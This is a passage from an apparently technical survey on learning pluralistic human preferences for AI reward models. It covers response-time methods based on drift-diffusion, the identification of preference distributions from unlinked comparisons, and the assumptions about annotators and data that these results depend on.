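Other methods recover the average type from unlinked labels alone, but they place stronger restrictions on the population. Ge and colleagues require all types to have the same length, and Aouad and colleagues require the population to be symmetric around its average. With response times, the average type can be recovered even if some people care more than others about everything and the population is asymmetric, as long as the boundary is shared.

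Gölz and colleagues' lower bound on distortion no longer applies either, because it covers only methods that use the labels alone. Echenique and colleagues show that choosing the response with the highest estimated average utility makes the distortion approach 1 as the number of annotators grows, but they don't show how many annotators would be enough.

The experiments support the theory, though none involves AI responses. In simulations with several distributions of preferences, the error of the response-time estimate kept shrinking after the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate had stopped falling. The response-time estimate was only moderately less accurate when the boundary had to be estimated than when it was known.

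They also used the same payment experiment as the 2025 paper, with 13,793 choices from 98 people. The target was the average of 98 preference vectors, each fitted to one participant's choices. Each vector had only two coordinates, one for the amount of money and one for the delay. From 5,000 anonymous timed answers, the new method came within about 4 degrees of the target's direction, while Bradley–Terry came within 6 to 7. Response times therefore helped, but Bradley–Terry was already close. The target is an imperfect benchmark, because fitting choices alone recovers each person's preferences multiplied by that person's caution.

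The assumption that people start weighing the responses immediately is easy to doubt for text. If everyone first spends the same fixed time reading, the boundary estimate grows without limit as the amount of data increases. Echenique and colleagues correct for this by using three values of λ to estimate the reading time and subtract it. They leave open the case where reading time varies between people.

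The other assumption is that everyone is equally cautious. If caution varies, the boundary estimate converges to that of the least cautious people, so the weights are wrong for everyone else. The error is small when people's boundaries are similar. Developers can also estimate a separate boundary for each observable group, such as everyone who used the same interface.

### Telling indifference from conflict

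Echenique and colleagues aim to estimate the average preference, but their model also implies that response times can distinguish indifferent annotators from annotators with opposing preferences. Suppose the labels split evenly between y and y′. In the units used above, annotators take 10 seconds on average if everyone is indifferent, but 4.8 seconds if half prefer y by 4 and half prefer y′ by 4.

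A short calculation extends this to any population with a shared boundary. Let f₀′ be the slope of f₀, the density of response times for an indifferent annotator. Using the density for drift v given earlier and integrating by parts, we find that for every annotator

E[2 f₀′(T) / f₀(T)] = v².

Averaging the left side over the population therefore gives the mean squared utility difference, without using the labels. In the linear model, this is qᵀM₂q, where M₂ is the second moment of the types. Asking about enough different directions q identifies M₂, which single unlinked comparisons generally cannot do. However, the calculation relies on fast answers reflecting strong preferences, so a population of hasty but indifferent annotators would look deeply divided.

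### Preferences without a fixed noise distribution

All of these results depend on the exact formulas of the drift-diffusion model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask what we can still learn without them. In their model, a utility difference is drawn at random each time someone chooses, from a distribution that can have almost any shape. The sign of the difference determines the choice, and its size determines the response time through a fixed decreasing function that we don't need to know. The randomness can represent one person's changing moods or differences between people.

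Choices alone then reveal nothing about which option has the higher average utility. In one of the paper's examples, attitudes to risk vary and 60% of people prefer a guaranteed payment of 1 to a 5% chance of 20, yet the lottery has the higher average utility.

With response times, a simple condition is enough. Let p be the share who choose y, and let F(t) and F′(t) be the shares of y's choosers and of y′'s choosers who have answered by time t. If

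p · F(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F′(t) for every t,

then y has at least as high an average utility as y′. In words, whatever time limit we set, at least as many people have chosen y within it as have chosen y′.

The proof relies on stronger preferences leading to faster answers, which means that the people who choose y within a given time are exactly those who prefer y by more than a certain amount. If the condition holds for every time limit, then at least as many people prefer y by more than any given amount as prefer y′ by more than that amount. The average difference therefore cannot favour y′.

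We can try this condition on the population in which one third prefer y by 4 and two thirds prefer y′ by about 1.05. Its labels split evenly, although y is better on average. If the annotators follow the drift-diffusion model with a = 1/2, those who choose y take 6.3 seconds on average and those who choose y′ take 9.1. More people choose y than y′ within any time limit, so the condition correctly favours y. The two approaches agree here because the weight w(t) falls steadily over time, so the weighted average of the choices cannot be negative whenever the condition holds.

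The condition never overrules a majority, because with no time limit it requires at least half of the people to choose y. In the population where 30% have v = 5 and 70% have v = −1, answers that take less than about 5 seconds mostly favour y and slower ones mostly favour y′, so the condition supports neither response. To conclude that the intense minority outweighs the majority, we need a specific model, such as drift-diffusion, to determine how much more a 2-second answer should count than an 8-second one.

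Stronger assumptions about the noise allow predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose the utility differences for each pair are spread symmetrically around their average. If 80% of people choose C over A, then 20% have a difference below zero, and by symmetry another 20% have a difference of more than twice the average. These are the fastest people to choose C, so the time by which 20% of everyone has chosen C over A shows how large C's average lead is. If that time is 3 seconds against A and 5 seconds against B, C's lead over B is smaller, so B must be better than A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that comparing mean or median times would not work.

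If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, as it does in the standard logit and probit models, response times predict the exact share who would choose A over B. For example, if most people prefer A to C and a smaller majority prefer B to C, the predicted share for A over B is the share who have chosen A over C by the time half of everyone has chosen B over C. The published version, *Time Will Tell* (2021), reports that these tools produced remarkably accurate predictions. *Who Likes It More?* (2025) similarly uses response times in large representative surveys to work out which option a group prefers and which of several populations prefers it more strongly.

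## Training reward models with response times

The ratio of mean choice to mean response time is easiest to calculate when there are many answers to the same question. But a reward model is trained on thousands of different pairs, most of which have only one choice and one noisy response time.

In an early study, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues used response times in a bandit algorithm, which learns by choosing what to try next, in this case which comparison to show. With a linear utility, it learned preferences from less data than choice-only methods. However, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) that its accuracy guarantee concerns a fixed question that people answer repeatedly.

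Developers more often train a neural network on a finished dataset. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training method for this case. They assume all annotators share one reward function, so their method can make a standard reward model more accurate but does not solve the problem of pooling the preferences of people who disagree.

### A loss that tolerates errors in the estimated time

Let z and T again stand for the choice and the response time, and let r be the reward difference that the model should learn. Sawarni and colleagues set the drift-diffusion boundary to 1, so r equals the mean choice divided by the mean time. The obvious approach is to train one model to predict the mean time m for each pair, and then train the reward model to minimise the average of

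(z − r·m)².

For any one pair, this gives r = (mean choice)/m, so if m is 10% too high, r is 9% too low. Errors in m are likely because the mean time is a strongly curved function of the reward, even when the reward is linear in the embedding.

The improved loss also uses r₀, a rough first estimate of the reward difference, which can come from ordinary training on the labels:

(z − (T − m)·r₀ − r·m)².

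If m is too high, the recorded times fall below it on average, and the extra term pushes the estimate of r back up. Minimising this loss for one pair gives

error in r = (error in m) × (error in r₀) / m.

Suppose the true reward difference is 2, which implies a mean time of 0.482. If m is 10% too high and r₀ is 10% too low, the first loss gives an estimate of 1.82 and the second gives 1.98. Small errors in m and r₀ barely affect the second estimate, a property statisticians call Neyman orthogonality. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the final estimate is asymptotically as accurate as if the developer had known the true mean times, provided the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of answers n grows.

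A developer can skip the separate time model, because the drift-diffusion formula gives the mean response time from r₀. The same approach could work for DPO, using the reward implied by an ordinary DPO model as r₀, but Sawarni and colleagues leave this for future work.

The extra term corrects for errors in m, but not for errors in the recorded times. Suppose every recorded time includes 0.048 units of reading time that the developer forgot to subtract. A model trained on these times learns an m that also includes the reading time. T − m then averages zero, so the extra term does nothing and the estimate is again 1.82. Sawarni and colleagues argue in an appendix that this mistake has only a second-order effect, because the leftover reading time cancels out of T − m. But the same cancellation disables the correction, so their claim seems too optimistic.

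### Why choices alone need so much data

Labels add little once almost everyone picks the same response. For a single pair with n answers, Sawarni and colleagues' formulas give the estimated reward difference a variance of about

cosh²(r)/n from choices alone,

r/(n·tanh r) from choices and times.

The first grows exponentially with r, while the second grows only linearly. The table shows how many answers are needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

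| Reward difference | Share choosing the better response | Answers needed, choices alone | Answers needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 98% | 1,400 | 210 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 550,000 | 500 |

The gap is this wide only when nearly every pair is lopsided. If a dataset also contains close pairs, their labels are still informative, and in a linear model they also help estimate the reward differences on lopsided pairs. Response times should then help less than the table suggests.

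### Tests on images and artificial rewards

For their most realistic test, Sawarni and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that several AI models generated from text prompts. They simulated both choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model rather than using people's, and treated the scores of PickScore, an existing reward model for images, as the true rewards. They then trained a small neural network on embeddings of the prompts and images with each of three losses: the ordinary choice-only loss, the simple time-based loss and the improved time-based loss. On 10,000 new pairs, the network trained with the improved loss had the smallest errors in reward and lost the least reward through wrong picks.

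The image results appear as graphs, but a table gives the results of a similar test in which random neural networks supplied the true rewards and the boundary was unknown. Each model learned from 2,000 simulated comparisons.

| | Choices alone | Simple time-based loss | Improved loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, boundary 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| Squared error, boundary 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
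| Reward lost through wrong picks, boundary 0.5 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Reward lost through wrong picks, boundary 2.5 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Most of the improvement in picking the better option came from using response times at all. The improved loss mainly made the estimated sizes of reward differences more accurate. In all these tests, the simulated annotators followed the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real people.

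### Using only the order of response times

*ResponseRank*, the method that compares strength labels only within the same annotator, treats response times in a similar way. It assumes only that faster answers tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, without assuming a formula that links time to preference. A group might contain one annotator's answers about texts of similar length. If that annotator takes a phone call during a comparison, the comparison drops to last place in its group, whether the call lasts two minutes or twenty.

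The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. Let s₁ be the predicted reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in the faster of two comparisons, and s₂ the same difference in the slower one. Training makes the following probability as high as possible:

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

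This is a Plackett–Luce model of a ranking with three entries. The third entry is a dummy that has a score of zero and always comes last. Its position pushes both differences to be positive, so the model learns which response won. If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the probability of the ranking is 0.49. Swapping the two values, so that the slower answer has the larger difference, lowers it to 0.22. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix timed and untimed labels.

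The team first tested the method on simulated annotators. They ran 100 trials, each with 50 training comparisons split at random into five groups. They multiplied the groups' response times by different amounts to simulate some people being much slower than others. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons for three ways of simulating answers.

| Training method | No noise | Drift-diffusion | Bradley–Terry with noisy times |
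|---|---|---|---|
| Choices alone | 77.7% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Times ranked within groups | 82.1% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Times ranked across all groups | 73.3% | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Times used as exact measurements | 64.2% | 71.4% | 64.8% |

When speeds differed, ignoring response times worked better than comparing them across groups. When the team removed the speed differences, treating times as exact measurements became the most accurate method in the first and last columns, where its formula matched the simulation. Using only the order of the times therefore loses some information but protects against a wrong formula. The gain was smallest with drift-diffusion, where response times were the noisiest measure of preference strength.

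### The test with human times on chatbot responses

*ResponseRank* also used real response times from MultiPref, whose 227 annotators compared language model responses. The team divided the comparisons into eight length ranges and grouped two together only if they came from the same annotator and the same range. They ranked at most two comparisons at a time. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, as a reward model and repeated the training 30 times with different splits of the data.

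Response times did not help, and the team suspects this is because of how MultiPref recorded them. The recorded time also covered rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, saying how strong the preference was and giving reasons. An annotator with a strong preference might have taken longer because they had more to explain.

Using annotators' stated strength of preference with the same ranking method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised it by 3.0 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. But agreement is a poor substitute for strength of preference when people are divided. The team's formula gives a score of zero to both a two-two split between clear preferences and four ties, so it cannot distinguish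 conflict from indifference.

This one negative result does not settle whether response times work for text, because MultiPref did not time the decision separately. Better data are scarce. Echenique and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times. *ResponseRank* suggests trying again with datasets in which annotators have less to do.

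### Adapting to people the model has never seen

Response times can also help a reward model adjust to new people without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. The model receives some comparisons answered by people of a new type and predicts how people of that type would answer another one.

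Their theory covers a simplified transformer with a single layer. It summarises the new type by one vector, the average of z·q over the examples, where q is again the embedding difference. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix U that it learned in training. With unlimited examples, the summary for a type θ becomes

μ(θ) = E[tanh(θ · q/2) q].

To predict correctly for everyone, the model would need one matrix that turns μ(θ) back into θ for every type. Sun and colleagues prove that for some populations and questions, the predicted probabilities stay wrong for some types no matter how many examples the model gets.

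A case with one coordinate shows why. If q is always 1 or −1, a type with θ = 1 has a summary of 0.46, and a type with θ = 4 has a summary of 0.96. The matrix is a single number, which must be 2.16 to recover θ for the first type and 4.15 for the second. A model that has learned 2.16 predicts that the second type picks its favourite 89% of the time, but the true figure is 98%.

The theorem does not prove Sun and colleagues' conclusion that adapting to unseen people from binary labels is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures". The obstacle is the fixed matrix, not a lack of information in the labels. In the example, a model that could apply a curved function to 0.46 and 0.96 would recover 1 and 4, because the two inputs differ. More generally, when the Bradley–Terry model and linear utility hold, as the theorem assumes, ordinary logistic regression recovers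 θ from enough varied comparisons from one type.

Response times remove the obstacle by making the summary linear in θ. Sun and colleagues have K people of the same type answer each question, then divide their average choice by their average time. With a boundary of 1/2, this ratio approaches 2θ · q as K grows. Averaging the ratio times q over many questions gives 2Σθ, where Σ is the average of the matrix qqᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ then recovers θ, up to the factor of 2, for every type, including types absent from training. The squared error of the prediction shrinks as K, the number of examples and the amount of training data grow.

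The need for K people is a serious restriction. Dividing one person's choice by their response time gives a badly biased estimate, so the developer must either already know which annotators share the same preferences or ask one person the same question repeatedly.

In simulations, response times improved accuracy only for types of people who differed from those in the training data. For these new types, they raised the simplified model's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% and that of GPT-2, an older language model, from 69.4% to 87.5%. For familiar types, they reduced the simplified model's accuracy from 93.6% to 87.8% and GPT-2's from 92.5% to 90.5%.

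Sun and colleagues also used real choices and response times from 42 people in a food experiment. Each option was a pair of foods, and the participant would receive one of the two at random. They set aside a small group of participants, treated them as one new type and trained GPT-2 on the others.

| Examples from the new group | Accuracy with choices alone | Accuracy with choices and times |
|---|---|---|
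| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

These gains are encouraging because the response times came from people. But the embeddings were built from each participant's ratings of the foods, so the model's inputs already included what everyone liked, and it only had to learn how participants turned those ratings into choices. Developers don't have ratings like these for chatbot responses.

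### What else changes response time

Choosing between snacks takes little reading, but reading two 300-word responses takes 2.4 minutes at 250 words a minute. An annotator who takes 10% longer to read them needs about 14 more seconds. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, an indifferent annotator took 10 seconds on average and one with a very strong preference took 2, so small differences in reading speed could hide the whole effect of preference strength.

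Researchers have corrected for some of these influences, though often only in part.

| What changes the time | Correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Personal speed and caution | *ResponseRank* compares times within one annotator; Echenique and colleagues suggest a separate boundary for each observable group | Changes in one person's habits |
| Text length | *ResponseRank* groups texts by length | Texts of equal length that are harder to read |
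| Fixed reading time | Echenique and colleagues estimate and subtract it; Sawarni and colleagues treat it as known | Reading time that varies between people or texts |
| Fatigue | *ResponseRank* proposes grouping by labelling session | No test of this on human times |
| Distraction | *ResponseRank* uses only the order of times; Sawarni and colleagues cap very long ones | Distracted annotators still look indifferent |
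| Difficulty of judging correctness | None | All of it |

Fatigue can distort response times in either direction. A tired annotator may read more slowly, which makes their preferences look weaker, or click without much thought, which makes their preferences look stronger. Grouping responses by session would help with differences between days, but addressing a decline during a long session would require splitting it into shorter groups.

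Distraction mostly lengthens response times, and capping or ranking the times limits the effect of a single long pause. Neither method helps with accidental fast clicks, which still look like strong preferences.

The difficulty of judging correctness may be the most serious problem with using response times in AI training. Suppose an annotator compares two maths solutions, one of which has an error in the ninth line. The annotator cares a great deal about correctness but needs three minutes to find the error. The same annotator rejects a rude reply in five seconds. A method that equates long response times with weak preferences would give far more weight to the rudeness than to the error.

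Comparing times within one annotator and one length range does not fix this, because the maths solutions and the rude reply could fall into the same group. More data would not help either, because the drift in the drift-diffusion model depends on both how much someone cares and how easy the difference is to see. If one annotator cares twice as much as another but finds the difference half as easy to see, their choices and times follow the same pattern.

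Developers could reduce the problem by comparing times only within one kind of task, such as maths or casual conversation, since *ResponseRank* can form groups from any information of this kind. But even among maths problems, some errors are easier to find than others. A reward model trained on these times could still learn to penalise obvious mistakes more than subtle ones that matter just as much to users.

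## The conditions on which identification rests

Methods that do not use response times can also mislead a developer. Each theorem relies on assumptions about annotators and questions, and if one of them is false, more data only makes the developer more confident in a wrong answer.

### Equal length for every type

Ge and colleagues give every type a length of 1, for single comparisons as well as for richer questions. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators favour warmth with a weight of 1 and 40% oppose it with a weight of 2. Making a response warmer by one unit then changes average utility by

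0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2.

Under the deterministic rule, an annotator with a weight of −2 gives the same answers as one with a weight of −1. The formula for the average type therefore returns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the developer would make the model warmer even though this lowers average utility. The developer could not detect the mistake even with a thousand comparisons per person.

The result of setting equal lengths depends on the units of the embedding. This is a problem even if one defends equal lengths as a fairness rule that gives everyone the same say, which would make +0.2 correct by definition. For example, if one annotator cares only about brevity, with type (1, 0), and another cares only about warmth, with type (0, 1), a change that adds one unit of brevity and removes one unit of warmth gives them +1 and −1, an average of zero. If the developer multiplies the warmth coordinate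 by 10 and again sets both lengths to 1, neither annotator would answer any comparison differently, but the same change now gives them +1 and −10, an average of −4.5.

Random errors provide some information about length, because people with strong preferences make fewer of them. The table shows how many people choose the warmer response under the Bradley–Terry rule.

| Difference in warmth | Opponents have weight 2 | Opponents have weight 1 |
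|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 59.9% |

When the responses differ a lot, hardly anyone makes an error, and the labels again show only how many people prefer each response. When they differ only slightly, most labels favor the response with the higher average utility, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. A developer who asked about small enough differences could therefore get the sign of the average right without assuming equal lengths. But telling 49.5% from an even split at two standard errors would take about 41,000 labels.

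Errors measure a person's weight only relative to that person's noise. Someone who opposes warmth with a weight of 1 and half the usual noise gives the same pattern of answers as someone who opposes it with a weight of 2 and the usual noise. The minority in the example might care twice as much as the majority, or it might read more carefully. The average weight on warmth is −0.2 in the first case and +0.2 in the second.

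Response times have the same limitation. With the boundary and time units used earlier, supporters of warmth would take 9.2 seconds on average and opponents 7.6, so a developer could see that the minority decides faster. But doubling a person's drift, boundary and noise together changes neither their choices nor their response times. The drift-diffusion model sets everyone's noise to the same level, and comparisons of utility between people depend on that assumption.

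Preferences can also be measured in money. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) considers a model in which a person's utility is the value of an option minus its price. It proves that unlinked choices identify the whole distribution of willingness to pay if prices vary widely enough. Suppose 60% of people would pay up to $1 to get y instead of y′, and 40% would pay up to $2 to get y′ instead of y. Everyone chooses y if the developer discounts it by more than $2, 60% do if the discount is smaller or y costs less than $1 extra, and nobody does if y costs more than $1 extra. From the prices at which people switch, the developer can calculate that the average willingness to pay for y instead of y′ is −$0.20. But adding up dollars assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, which gives more weight to people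 who can easily afford to pay.

We cannot determine from choices alone which utility scale is right. Sher and colleagues point out that any order-preserving transformation of a person's utilities leaves that person's choices unchanged.

### Linear utility in a known embedding

The theorems about preference types also assume that utility is linear in an embedding the developer knows. Ge and colleagues' results, the best-of-three theorem for linear utility and the regression on timed answers all make this assumption. To support it, Ge and colleagues cite the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in their embedding space.

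This can fail for response length. Suppose the embedding records the word count and most people like medium-length responses. Linear utility can only rise or fall steadily with the word count, so it cannot peak at a medium length such as 275 words. A developer can test this even with unlinked answers. Going from 50 to 275 words changes the embedding by the same amount as going from 275 to 500, so if nothing else differs, the share of people who prefer the longer response should be the same in both comparisons. If 90% prefer 275 words to 50 but only 30% prefer 500 to 275, the model is wrong.

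Adding the square of the word count w as a new coordinate would fix this case, because a utility of −(w − 275)² equals 550w − w² plus a constant, which is linear in w and w².

Other gaps in an embedding are harder to find. Sher and colleagues give the example of cars, where researchers can measure speed and fuel economy but not looks or a feeling of luxury. If the funny responses in a dataset also tend to be warm, and the embedding does not capture humour, a developer could conclude that annotators like warmth when they actually like jokes. A larger embedding makes such omissions less likely, but the developer then needs responses that also vary along each added coordinate.

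### Questions that cover every direction

Ge and colleagues assume that response pairs can differ in any direction. If all available pairs differed only in brevity, Ana and Ben, who agree about brevity but disagree about warmth, would have the same utility difference on every question. Nobody could tell their population from one in which everyone likes warmth, or one in which everyone dislikes it. Second comparisons, strength labels and response times would not help, because they all depend on the same utility difference.

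With Bradley–Terry errors and types of length 1, the developer could work out the size of the hidden weight but not its sign. If the weight on brevity is 0.8, the weight on warmth must be 0.6 or −0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. With more than two coordinates, the developer also could not tell how the hidden weight divides among them.

This would do no harm if the trained model's responses also differed only in brevity. But training changes what the model produces, and the new responses can vary in ways the labelled pairs did not. The reward model's scores for such responses have no basis in the annotators' answers.

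Some variation in warmth may not be enough to tell Ana and Ben apart. Under the deterministic rule, they disagree only when the difference in warmth between two responses is more than 4/3 times the difference in brevity. If every pair in a dataset is below that ratio, Ana and Ben always give the same answers.

Random errors weaken the requirement considerably, at least in theory. If types have bounded length, Bradley–Terry win rates change so smoothly with the embedding difference q that their exact values in any small region determine them everywhere. The best-of-three theorem also needs only a small region of embeddings. In practice, a developer has only estimates, and small errors in them can become very large when extrapolated far beyond the region.

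A developer can check coverage before collecting any labels by measuring how much the embedding differences vary in each direction. If they barely vary in some direction, the developer could create new pairs, for example by having a language model rewrite a response to be warmer but otherwise the same. Ge and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem and leave open what one can learn when the available questions remain limited.

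### What choices reveal without an embedding

Sher and colleagues' main result shows how much identification depends on the embedding. In their basic model, each person ranks a fixed list of options and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. Researchers know what share of people choose each option from every possible menu, but they cannot tell which choices from different menus were made by the same person. These shares determine how common each ranking is when there are three options, but not when there are four or more.

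Suppose A and B are correct answers to a question, A formal in tone and B friendly, while C and D are wrong answers, C formal and D friendly. Everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C, so each person prefers the same tone whether the answer is correct or wrong. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D, so each person prefers one tone for correct answers and the other for wrong ones.

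Every menu gives the same choice shares in both populations. When A and B are both available, they split the choices evenly; when only one of them is available, everyone picks it; and when neither is, C and D split the choices evenly. Unlinked choices therefore cannot show whether people who like a formal tone in one case also like it in the other.

The problem gets worse as the list grows, because the number of possible rankings grows much faster than the number of choice shares.

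| Options | Possible rankings | Choice shares from all menus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 120 | 75 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 441 |

For four options, the 28 shares are not enough to determine the 24 unknowns, because many of the shares are redundant. Sher and colleagues show that they provide at most 23 independent equations.

Even if everyone is known to like more of every quality, the distribution of rankings is not identified when the list contains four options that trade the qualities off against each other, such as responses that range from accurate but long to brief but less accurate. In the linear model, by contrast, single comparisons identify the whole type distribution if everyone values even one quality at least slightly.

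Even without an embedding, the shares determine how many people rank each option first, second and so on, a result that Sher and colleagues credit to earlier work. They also determine how many people prefer one menu to another. For example, a developer deciding whether to offer users drafts A and B or drafts C and D can show people all four and count how many choose A or B.

For other questions, Sher and colleagues calculate bounds. They use linear programming to find the largest and smallest share of people who could have a given ranking, across all mixtures of rankings that fit the data. In the example with formal and friendly answers, the share who rank the responses A, B, C, D could be anything from 0 to 50%. These calculations quickly become impractical as the number of options grows, since ten options already have 3.6 million rankings.

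A second answer from each person would distinguish the two populations in the example. If the developer asked everyone to choose between A and B and then between C and D, each person would choose the same tone twice in the first population and different tones in the second. Sher and colleagues likewise explain that observing the same people's choices from enough menus identifies the distribution of rankings, as long as their preferences stay the same.

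### Keeping answers linked

Ge and colleagues' two-comparison theorem requires knowing which answers came from the same annotator. For each annotator, they draw two directions q and q′ at random. If the annotator picks the first response both times, they record a table in which each coordinate of q is multiplied by each coordinate of q′. Otherwise they record zeros. The average table divided by c_d², the square of the constant from the single-comparison formula, is the second moment. If answers aren't linked, the developer can't tell whether the same person picked the first response both times and cannot calculate this average. EM-DPO also needs linked answers to classify individual annotators, and *ResponseRank* needs them to make comparisons within one annotator.

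Few public datasets provide linked answers. Two that do are PRISM and PluriHarms, both of which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. PluriHarms is less useful for training because its annotators rate how harmful prompts are instead of comparing responses. MultiPref also links answers, but its roughly 40,000 labels come from only 227 people, about 176 labels each, so it contains a lot of information about a small group.

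Several labels on the same pair, such as the individual judgments that Zhang and colleagues released for HelpSteer2, show when people disagree about those two responses. They don't show whether the same people also disagree about another pair unless the developer knows who gave each label.

Privacy is one reason to delete identifiers. A long record of someone's answers about politics, religion or health could identify them even under a pseudonym, since 20 comparisons have about a million possible answer patterns, while two have only four. The two-comparison theorem does not require a lasting identity for each annotator, so a developer could store an annotator's two answers in one row and delete the name.

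How hard it is to collect two comparisons from the same person depends on who the annotators are. Contractors often label hundreds of pairs anyway, so recording which answers came from the same annotator takes almost no extra work. On a public website, many visitors may vote once and leave, and those who answer a second question may have stronger views than the rest. Comparing the first answers of people who stayed with those of people who left would reveal some of this bias, though the two groups could still differ in ways that one answer doesn't show.

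### Independent errors

Linked answers reveal real divisions only if a person's errors are unrelated across questions. Ge and colleagues assume this when they extend their results to inconsistent annotators. They also assume that the order in which two responses are listed doesn't affect the probability of choosing each one. Someone who always picks the first-listed response violates this assumption.

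Suppose nobody prefers either y or y′, but 20% of annotators always pick the first-listed response and the rest choose at random. The developer asks each annotator the question twice in the same order, with half seeing y first and half seeing y′ first. The 20% always repeat their answer and the others do so half the time, so the two answers agree 60% of the time. The labels split evenly between y and y′. A population in which 10% always choose y, 10% always choose y′ and the rest are indifferent and choose at random would give the same agreement rate and the same even split.

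The developer can look for this habit by measuring how often people choose the first-listed response. They do so 60% of the time in the first population and 50% in the second. But if 10% of people always picked the first response and another 10% always picked the last, the rate would still be 50%.

Reversing the order of the responses in the second question is a better check, because an annotator who chooses by position will then choose a different response. The table shows how often the two answers agree when every annotator it doesn't mention chooses at random.

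| Population | Same order | Reversed order | Random order each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% always pick the first-listed response | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% have a firm preference, half for each response | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% always pick the first-listed response and another 20% have a firm preference, half for each response | 70% | 50% | 60% |

Always reversing the order would overcorrect. In the last row, agreement falls to 50%, as if nobody had a preference. Choosing the order at random for each question gives the correct figure in every row, and the gap between the first two columns shows how many people choose by position.

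Ge and colleagues' procedure already includes this remedy, because drawing q at random makes both orders equally likely. An annotator who always picks the first-listed response contributes tables that average to zero, which shrinks the estimate but does not create a false division. If 20% of annotators have this habit and the rest answer deterministically, the estimated second moment is 20% too small. The developer could notice this because the squared coordinates of a type of length 1 add up to 1, so the diagonal entries of the second moment should too, but here they would add up to 0.8.

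Random order does not correct for other habits. An annotator who always picks the longer response to avoid reading closely gives the same answers as one who likes long responses. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem with instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. If both apply their own definitions consistently, repeating questions will not reveal the misunderstanding. The researchers suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups treat the same item differently.

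### Preferences that last from one answer to the next

Linked answers also have to reflect the same preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do, and propose four checks. Developers can test whether people give the same answer when asked again on another occasion, whether rewording a question changes the answer, whether the order of presentation matters, and whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent.

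For the first check, the team examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the annotator had no real opinion in 57% of the cases and had formed one on the spot in 32%. Because the team selected these cases for their inconsistency, the percentages do not measure how common either problem is among annotators in general.

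PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the reworded version 0.

Such inconsistencies can affect the majority's verdict. When the team removed the least consistent annotators, the verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes.

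According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. In the results section, however, 13.2 points is the difference in mean rating between the more consistent half of annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the mean by only about 6.6 points.

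Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm ratings downwards, but the limits of the scale could explain part of the pattern. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points, so filtering for consistency might select strict annotators as well as reliable ones. The team leaves open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

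If people's preferences change between questions, a developer who links each person's answers over time will underestimate how divided the population is. Suppose each Ana and each Ben has a 20% chance of switching to the opposite view on warmth before the second question. The estimated second moment for warmth then falls from 0.36 to 0.36 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.216. Methods that use a single graded answer or best-of-three choice avoid this error, but they measure how tastes vary at one moment, so they cannot separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person.

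To separate the two, a developer could ask some annotators the second question a few minutes later and others a week later. If answers a week apart show less division, some of the division within a single session was temporary. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating questions is expensive, but argue that even a few repeats would be informative, though they don't know how few would be enough.

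## How many annotators are needed and what the result can be used for

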